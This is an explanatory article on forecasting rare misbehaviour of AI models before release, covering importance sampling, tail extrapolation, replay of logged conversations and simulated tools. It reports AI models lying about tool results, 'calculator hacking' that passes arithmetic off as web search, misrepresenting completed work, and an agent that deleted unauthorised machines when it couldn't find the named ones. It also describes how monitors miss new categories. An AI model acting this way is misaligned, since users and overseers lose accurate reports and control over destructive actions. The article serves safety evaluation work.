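Adaptive search can therefore be much better than a fixed test at separating safe models from unsafe ones, but it does not estimate how often failures occur. If the company's attackers fail to make the agent delete a copy of a production database, that is good evidence that the agent is hard to provoke. To estimate deletions per month from this result, the company would also need to know how often live sessions put comparable pressure on the agent.

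### The smallest rate an audit could detect

The rule of three works only for an event that someone has defined and looked for. Williams and colleagues wanted to make a similar claim about kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody had yet described. Before examining GPT-5.4's live traffic, they registered a forecast that no new kind would occur at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold".

They assumed that their audit would find any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there would be at most ten such types. The threshold $\theta$ is the lowest rate at which a type is very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times in $N$ sampled items:

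$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

Allowing each of the ten types a 0.5% chance of being missed keeps the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%. With about 700,000 items, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000. A type with exactly that rate would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample, so requiring ten occurrences and allowing for ten types raises the threshold almost sevenfold.

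The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the forecast. But assuming that the audit finds any type occurring ten times is a strong assumption. If it reliably detected only types that occurred at least 50 times, the threshold would be 10 per 100,000.

The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found one behaviour, calculator hacking, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues consider this evidence limited. Calculator hacking was also relatively common, at 11 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2's traffic and 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's. A more direct check would be to plant ten examples of an invented misbehaviour in the sample without telling the auditors what it is.

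Even with a perfect audit, a behaviour just under the threshold could occur about 28,000 times in a billion turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling in a way that makes misbehaviour more likely, then correcting for that bias.

### Sampling from a model made to misbehave

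The standard way to do this is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an output $x$ from the real system, and let $h(x)$ equal 1 if that output is harmful and 0 if not. Instead of sampling from $p$, investigators sample from a different distribution $q$ that produces harm more often, and weight each output by $p(x)/q(x)$. The weights cancel the change of distribution, much as design weights cancel unequal chances of selection:

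$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular query. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering its internal activations away from refusal, then sample its answers and weight them. Suppose the real model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Those weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably yield no harmful answers.

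Ordinary tests can easily miss such rare answers because they often sample only one answer per query. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful queries. Only 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer when the researchers took the single answer built from the model's most likely next words, but 74% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers per query.

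A test of the method compared its estimates for five small open models with the rates found by sampling 10,000 answers per query. The weighted estimates generally agreed with those rates while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out queries for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, which are the rarest cases. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling. The same model also graded the answers for both sets of estimates, so their agreement doesn't show that the grading was right.

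Importance sampling requires that the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the real model can. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by blending the two models or by switching back to the real one partway through an answer. But a possible answer may still be too unlikely to appear in the sample. Suppose half of the real model's harmful answers are subtly wrong advice, while the unsafe version almost always produces blatant harm. Most samples of 500 answers will contain no subtle cases, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

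The method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, so a company that rents its model from a provider usually can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They outline an extension to longer conversations, but it needs a simulated user, and small errors in the statistical weights multiply over many turns.

A harm rate for one query is also a poor guide to live use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the rewording that had the highest rate. To draw conclusions about a service, investigators need estimates for a representative sample of queries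 and a way to predict the harm rates of the worst queries outside that sample.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make that prediction from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when given the query. They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line in the upper tail:

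$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries. If $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by a constant factor. Suppose $p$ is $10^{-6}$ for the worst query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. The tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third, so the method predicts about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A company could therefore forecast a serious failure even if none occurred in its test.

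Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler curve fitted to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tested method.

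Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, because researchers can read that directly from the model's output probabilities. But harmful answers can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

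A forecast of the worst query can also miss the overall risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues calculate this combined probability separately and find that it can be high in practice even when the probability for each query is low.

The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. It fails if attackers learn from earlier attempts, or if the test set is too small to include any of the real tail. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can also change the forecast considerably. The tests covered forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation set, and accuracy beyond that is unknown. Angell and colleagues also report good predictions for unseen queries, but they split their rewordings at random, so most of the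 original requests probably had versions in both halves.

### Estimating rare inputs from a model's internals

A dangerous input may be so rare that no test set contains anything like it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the general problem low-probability estimation. They try to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) will be a particular rare token, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

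"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial system. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for random sampling to be useful.

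Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs likely to trigger the token and then weighting them. This fails if the search finds no trigger, because the estimate is then zero. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

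Activation extrapolation is an alternative that works without finding a trigger. One version splits each recorded internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning about 65,000 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate can be badly wrong if the two parts, though uncorrelated, still depend on each other. In the tests, this version did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

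Wu and Hilton's main score penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, but they got much the same results with a score that treats the two equally. The main score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities for a real system. They found that input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

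Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the final probability is one in a million. Investigators don't have to sample a one-in-a-million event directly, but they must generate new internal states at each stage from a fitted distribution, and the estimate is biased if that distribution does not match the real one. When under- and overestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it errs on the high side. A company worried about deleted databases might reasonably prefer overestimates. Neither method has yet produced an estimate for anything like a coding agent's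 full session.

### Abilities and tools missing from the old data

None of these methods can account for situations missing from the distribution it starts from. Suppose the invented company's new release gives the agent its first tool for managing customers' backups. The 200,000 old sessions contain no deleted backups because the old agent had no access to them, yet the rule of three still gives the same 15 a month as before. If customers turn the tool on in 5% of sessions, and the agent wrongly deletes a backup in 1 in 1,000 of those, there will be 50 deletions a month.

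Importance sampling doesn't help, because $h(x)$ is zero for every session without the tool, however the sessions are weighted. The straight line fitted to the ten riskiest queries describes only queries of the same kinds. Rerunning old conversations with the new model has the same limitation. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to step changes in what a model can do, and that even skewed sampling would be insufficient if old conversations do not bring out the new risk.

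Wu and Hilton discuss defining a distribution wide enough to give every possible live input at least a small probability. This could show that some input causes catastrophic behaviour. But the resulting probability would depend on how someone chose to spread probability across the inputs, so it would not measure how often the system would cause harm in use.

The company needs evidence from the new tool itself, which it could get by running the new agent on copies of customers' backups. If 3,000 realistic test sessions produced no wrongful deletion, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 wrongful deletion per 1,000 sessions that use the tool. With 50,000 such sessions a month, that bound still allows 50 wrongful deletions a month, and lowering it to five would take 30,000 clean test sessions. Both bounds also depend on the company correctly guessing how customers will use a tool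 they have never had.

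## Replaying logged conversations with a new model

Most requests to a new model will resemble those customers made to the old one. The invented company's logs are therefore full of realistic requests, but the replies come from the model it is about to retire. In prefix resampling, the tester keeps a recorded conversation up to and including a chosen user message (the prefix) and lets the new model write what comes next.

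OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. It published the method in June 2026, in the paper by Williams and colleagues, together with a test of how well its forecasts matched live use. The procedure is:

1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen user message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model answer each one, in a set-up as close as possible to the live service.
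3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add the important ones to the list, then freeze the grader's instructions for every category.
5. Grade the replies. The share that falls in each category is the forecast of its live rate.
6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's live traffic and compare.

Replaying logged conversations can reveal failures that the old logs do not contain, because the new model writes the replies being examined. The sample size still limits how rare a failure it can find. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

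The audit can also miss new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested a related monitor, which rates the misbehaviour of its coding agents from 0 to 4, by deleting a category from the monitor's instructions and rerunning the monitor on cases from that category. Of the cases that had scored 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases that score 3 or 4, so they could have missed more than half the examples of a serious new problem. OpenAI is adding stages that pass unusual low-scoring cases to reviewers.

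### What the forecast estimates

Let $X$ be the new model and $Y$ the old one. Let $D_Y$ be the distribution of prefixes in the old model's traffic, and let $\mu_X(h)$ be the probability that $X$'s reply to prefix $h$ falls in category $c$. Prefix resampling estimates

$$r_c(X \to Y) = E_{h \sim D_Y}\left[\mu_X(h)\right]$$

which is the new model's behaviour in the old model's conversations. The live rate is

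$$r_c(X) = E_{h \sim D_X}\left[\mu_X(h)\right].$$

The prefixes differ partly because users bring different tasks to a new model, and partly because every prefix that goes past the opening message contains the old model's replies. Suppose the invented company's old agent often misread folder names, so many logged conversations include a correction from the user. If the new agent reads the names properly, the replay will test it on many corrections it would never have needed and leave out situations that its own mistakes would create.

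Testers could let the conversation run for several turns, but they would have to simulate the user's replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Simulated users also introduce bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models simulating users. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. A replay with such users would probably miss failures that occur when a customer loses patience.

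For its internal coding agents, OpenAI took prefixes from some conversations with the old model and some with a nearly finished version of the new one, which staff were already using. The prefixes therefore include some of the situations that result from the new model's own behavior, at least in the kind of work that staff do.

The method gives a rate per turn, but the invented company's estimand is a rate per session, so the company would still have to convert the result.

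### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, of which 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. The misalignment categories refine a list from OpenAI's December 2025 work on production evaluations, which also tried to anticipate misbehaviour from real traffic. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

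About 200,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and about 700,000 came from the GPT-5.4 deployment. They are the filtered ChatGPT traffic described earlier, which excludes business, staff and coding-agent use. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

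The table gives eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
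| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the three forecast releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the live rate. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's live rates. The two forecasts also have almost the same median error, about 1.5.

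A better test of the method is whether it predicts changes in the rates. In 13 cases, the live rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, did so in 7. Three of its six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of zero on these prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

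The simulation had more trouble beating the assumption that rates would not change. Its forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's live rate than GPT-5.2's old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The 8 of 11 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed, and nobody knows before release which those will be. But the main reason to run the simulation is to get warnings, which an assumption of no change can never give. For example, the simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

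None of these comparisons tests the graders. The same grader produces the forecast and the live rate, so if it wrongly flags 50 harmless replies per 100,000 in both, the two figures will agree even though both are wrong.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their audit would have caught it before release, but a team that read only GPT-5's replies could not have found it, because it began with the next model.

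The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was much worse. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied an 85% drop, but the rate more than tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

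This gap is too large to be due to chance. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases in 200,000 replies, while the live rate would have produced about 70.

### Finding the source of an error

To find out where their errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own live traffic. This gives a rate between the forecast and the live rate, and splits the total error into two factors:

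$$\frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to Y)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X)}{r_c(X \to X)}}_{\text{test set-up}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X \to Y)}}_{\text{old prefixes}}$$

In the set-up factor, the numerator and denominator use the same model and mix of prefixes, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from how the testers ran the model. In the prefix factor, both use the same model and set-up, so the difference comes from using the old model's conversations.

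The replay set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the set-up contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the replay pipeline and the one serving ChatGPT, which it has since fixed. Preparing the data can also distort the measured rate. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations made the grader wrongly flag some replies as containing fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than the other.

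This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can fix a test set-up more easily than they can predict what users will do. But the prefix errors were small for neighbouring models in one product, and they could be much larger for a release that changes what people use the product for. A forecast can also be right by luck because the two errors cancel, for example when the set-up halves a rate and the old prefixes double it.

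A company can run half of this check before release by replaying the old model on the start of its own logged conversations and comparing its replies with the logged ones. In the invented example, the company wants to know how often its agent tells a user that the code passed its tests when the agent never ran them. It replays 200,000 turns with each model.

| Replies graded | Available | False claims per 100,000 turns |
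|---|---|---|
| Old model, live | Before release | 40 |
| Old model, replayed on its own prefixes | Before release | 20 |
| New model, replayed on the old model's prefixes | Before release | 30 |
| New model, replayed on its own prefixes | After release | 33 |
| New model, live | After release | 66 |

The replay set-up halves the old model's rate from 40 to 20, so the new model's forecast of 30 is fairly compared with 20, which gives an increase of 50%. Comparing it with the old model's live rate of 40 would wrongly suggest an improvement. Applying the 50% increase to the live rate gives a forecast of 60. After release, the set-up factor turns out to be 66/33, or 2, and the prefix factor 33/30, or 1.1. The direct forecast of 30 was therefore too low by a factor of 2.2, the product of the two.

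The company should check that the gap is larger than chance would produce before attributing it to the set-up. Rates of 40 and 20 per 100,000 here mean 80 and 40 cases, which is clearly a real difference. If the event were twenty times rarer, the same twofold gap would be four cases against two, which could easily be due to chance.

Scaling the forecast like this assumes that the set-up distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which may not be true. In a rough test using the published figures for GPT-5.4's nine disallowed-content categories, scaling would have brought four forecasts closer to the live rate, moved four further away and left one unchanged. For harassment, it raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the live rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, further from the live rate of 11.4. The company should probably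 use the comparison between replays to judge the direction of a change, and treat the scaled rate as a rough figure.

OpenAI now compares replays in this way. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would give 10% fewer replies that conceal uncertainty than GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer that misrepresent completed work. It used a significance threshold at which one in ten comparisons with no real difference would appear significant by chance, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error from the set-up was still a factor of 1.5, and several gaps were too large to be noise.

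OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the pipeline so much. The invented company could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old pipeline and graders until it has checked the forecast. It should also draw its prefixes from the most recent weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled from longer periods, and their later analysis suggests that recent traffic would have worked better.

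### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent uses tools to read files, run commands and contact other services, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. To replay a turn faithfully, the tester needs those tools to respond as they would have at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, sampled from those for which they had the complete state of the code. The simulating model had four aids:

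- the original run, so that it could give an identical call the identical response and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could execute commands
- a searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, another model judged which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was the real one. The two appeared in random order. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

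A score near 50% does not prove that the simulation predicts the right rate of harm. A simulator that was perfect in 99% of runs and obviously fake in the other 1% would score 49.5%. Serious misbehaviour is far rarer than 1%. In OpenAI's replays for GPT-5.5, 0.01% of runs reached the second-highest level of severity and none reached the highest. If all the serious cases fell within the fake 1%, the forecast could be badly wrong despite the score.

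One of OpenAI's incidents shows how this could happen. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed the processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. If a simulator had listed the three expected names, its response would have been plausible, and the model would have had no reason to pick the wrong machines.

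The score also depends on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol was both the model under test and the judge, the simulated run won only 42% of the time. OpenAI had changed both, so the drop may not be entirely due to a better judge. The simulator is also likely to do worse when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the original run then provides little guidance.

There are stricter ways to check a simulator. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate environments, compares each simulated step with a label that a program can verify. *MCP-Persona* (2026) recreates a real tool's state, gives the same state to the simulated tool, and compares their responses. This distinguishes faulty logic in the simulator from missing data. However, its similarity measures count shared wording, so they can rate "deleted" and "not deleted" as similar. The invented company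 would do better to compare the files that exist after each command.

Simulated tools may understate harm. The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in benchmarks with more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks may differ in other ways too, so realism may not account for the whole gap.

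The rates of misbehaviour are more direct evidence than the judge's score. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic with simulated tools, the rates were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. The replays for GPT-5.6 Sol forecast more severe misbehaviour than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how staff actually used the model. This forecast about coding agents was a useful success, but it covers one release inside one company.

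### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside reviewers do not have a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

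Misbehavior rates estimated from WildChat replays differed from live ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but are a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

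*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds results for two older OpenAI models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its live rate, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about tools. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, but the weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% contain only a greeting.

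Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a grader cannot tell whether a reply hid doubt without knowing how confident the model was.

Public prefixes also let researchers give models from different companies the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult artificial conversations, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Petri is meant to bring out serious misbehaviour, so the agreement could mean that ordinary chats also reveal a tendency towards it. Sheahan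 and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as invented facts drive both rankings. The OpenAI judge may also favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll tried a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the result does not rule this out.

An outside reviewer could use WildChat to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in chat and roughly estimate how common they are. By the rule of three, 100,000 replies will probably include at least one example of any behaviour with a rate of at least 3 per 100,000. The reviewer would have to watch for differences in configuration, because Sheahan and Carroll ran OpenAI's models with all the safeguards used in ChatGPT, and a model reached through an API may lack some of them.

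The accuracy figures are harder for outsiders to check because OpenAI's staff produced all of them using traffic that only OpenAI holds. WildChat may also predict ChatGPT's failures unusually well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. To find out whether the method works as well for other companies' models, those companies would need to replay WildChat with their models and compare the results with the failure rates in their live traffic, as Williams and colleagues have asked.

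## Replaying agents whose actions change what happens next

Prefix resampling works well for a single reply, because everything in the recorded conversation before that reply happened, and the grade does not depend on anything after it. A coding agent takes dozens of actions, and each one can change what the agent sees next. Once a new model acts differently from the old one, the rest of the recording describes events that would not have happened.

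In log replay, testers score a changed model or safeguard against a recorded run and assume that the rest of the run would have stayed the same, even though an agent's actions affect what happens next.

### A five-step run

In this invented run, a customer asks the coding agent to free up space in a folder called "reports". The folder contains a link, "archive", to a shared drive outside the folder. In the log replay, testers show the new model the recorded history up to each step and ask for its next action. In the last column, the new model works alone.

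| Step | Recorded run, old model | Log replay, new model | New model's own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder | Lists the folder | Lists the folder |
| 2 | Checks where the link leads | Sorts the files by age | Sorts the files by age |
| 3 | Deletes old reports, skips the link | Deletes old reports, skips the link | Deletes everything old, including files behind the link |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Runs the tests | Runs the tests, which fail because data is missing |
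| 5 | Reports success | Reports success | Recreates the data and reports success |

A tester using log replay would count five harmless actions. But in its own run, the new model deletes files outside the folder, which is the event the company wants to count. Log replay misses the deletion because it shows the new model the result of the old model's link check, which the new model never made itself. Log replay can also err in the other direction, by testing a careful new model in a bad situation that only the old model would have created.

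Log replay does correctly answer a narrower question, which is what the new model will do next in a given state. The outcome of the session also depends on everything that follows. Zhang writes the expected outcome as

$$Q^{\varphi}(s,a) = E\left[Y^{a,\varphi} \mid S = s\right]$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the next action and $\varphi$ the policy that chooses all later actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the old model made the later choices in the log, the log contains evidence about $Q$ for the old model's policy, not the new one's.

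Results can differ a lot depending on whether a model continues from a recorded history or from its own earlier replies. In a customer-support study that Zhang reviews, four fine-tuned models all improved when testers scored each turn against a recorded history. When the models had to continue from their own replies, the best configuration completed only 8 of 77 tasks that needed tools. This second test may have rejected some valid solutions, because the users' messages stayed fixed and the tool calls had to match a reference exactly.

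### The Replay Gap study

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how quickly a recording stops being valid. It studies routers, programs that save money by choosing a model for each request or, in an agent, for each step. Developers often evaluate routers by checking old logs to see what each model did.

The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a limit of 50 steps. Gonuguntla recorded a run with one model, then chose points 30% and 70% of the way through. At each point, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment by rerunning the recorded commands in a fresh container, and gave the recorded history to the model that would continue the run. One branch continued with a different model, and a control branch continued with the same model to show how much a run changes without a change of model.

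The two models were small versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Six sweeps of 30 tasks covered switches in both directions, for about 900 runs. The table shows what share of the recorded later steps came before the first difference and so still matched what happened.

| Switch | Point of switch | Still valid, same model | Still valid, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 27% | 3% |
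| Small to large | 70% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps were still valid, and about three-quarters of the runs differed at the first action. But in the control where the small model continued its own run from the early point, only 27% of the recording stayed valid, so much of the loss in the first row would have occurred without a switch. The switch from large to small is clearer evidence that switching matters, since validity fell from 74% to 8%.

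The measure also counts two commands as different if their text differs at all, and it then counts every later step as invalid. Listing a folder with an extra option changes no files, for example, so the figures probably overstate how often the environment changed.

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the outcome of a switch, by assuming that a task would end as it had when the second model ran it alone. This prediction was right in about 99% of 356 cases, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three real successes and predicted two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

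Five switched branches changed whether a task succeeded, compared with none of the 359 control branches. If such changes were equally likely in both kinds of branch, all five would occur in switched branches about 3% of the time. But the five came from only three tasks, and three independent changes would all occur in switched branches 12% of the time.

The study is therefore strong evidence that recorded steps go stale, but weak evidence about outcomes. It tested switching models mid-run, not safeguards or rates of harm, and success rates without a switch were between 0% and 3%. It also used only one agent program, one benchmark and one family of models. A more capable agent might more often reach the same result by a different route, in which case stale steps would distort a forecast of the outcome less.

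### Choosing between log replay and branched replay

Gonuguntla's method is a form of branched replay, in which testers rebuild the environment at a chosen point and let the new system continue from there. It takes far more work than log replay, so the invented company should use it only to measure quantities that need it.

| Quantity | Log replay | Branched replay |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's next action in a recorded state | Yes | Yes |
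| Alerts from a monitor that never intervenes | Yes | Not needed |
| The first action that a safeguard would block in a recorded run | Yes | Yes |
| The session's outcome if the new model takes over midway | No | Yes |
| The session's outcome if the new model runs all of it | No | Yes, from the first step |
| Incidence after users change their behaviour | No | No |

Log replay is exact for a silent monitor because the monitor cannot alter the run. Zhang gives a similar case, a gate that decides whether to start the agent. If the logs include the sessions the gate would allow, they record how those sessions turned out. Replay is not exact for a safeguard that blocks actions, because after the first block the agent may give up, ask the user or try another command.

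The branch point has to match the quantity being estimated. The company's new model will run whole sessions, so estimating incidence requires branches that start at the customer's opening request. A branch from step 20 is useful for studying a dangerous moment, but it has the same bias as a replay on the old model's prefixes.

Zhang adds that testers must be able to restore the full state and must say which policy controls the rest of the run. A container can restore files, but not a colleague's later edits or a website that has since changed. To reproduce those, the company would need copies or simulated tools. Gonuguntla checked the reconstruction by comparing return codes, which show whether a command succeeded. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% matched. A command can succeed and still list the wrong files, so the company should also compare the files and outputs.

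### Control branches and serving noise

Without a control branch, testers can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a recorded session ended in harm, and the old and new models would each do harm in 20% of attempts from the same starting point. A single run of the new model has an 80% chance of ending harmlessly. If it does, the new model will seem to have fixed the problem, even though a rerun of the old model would have had the same chance.

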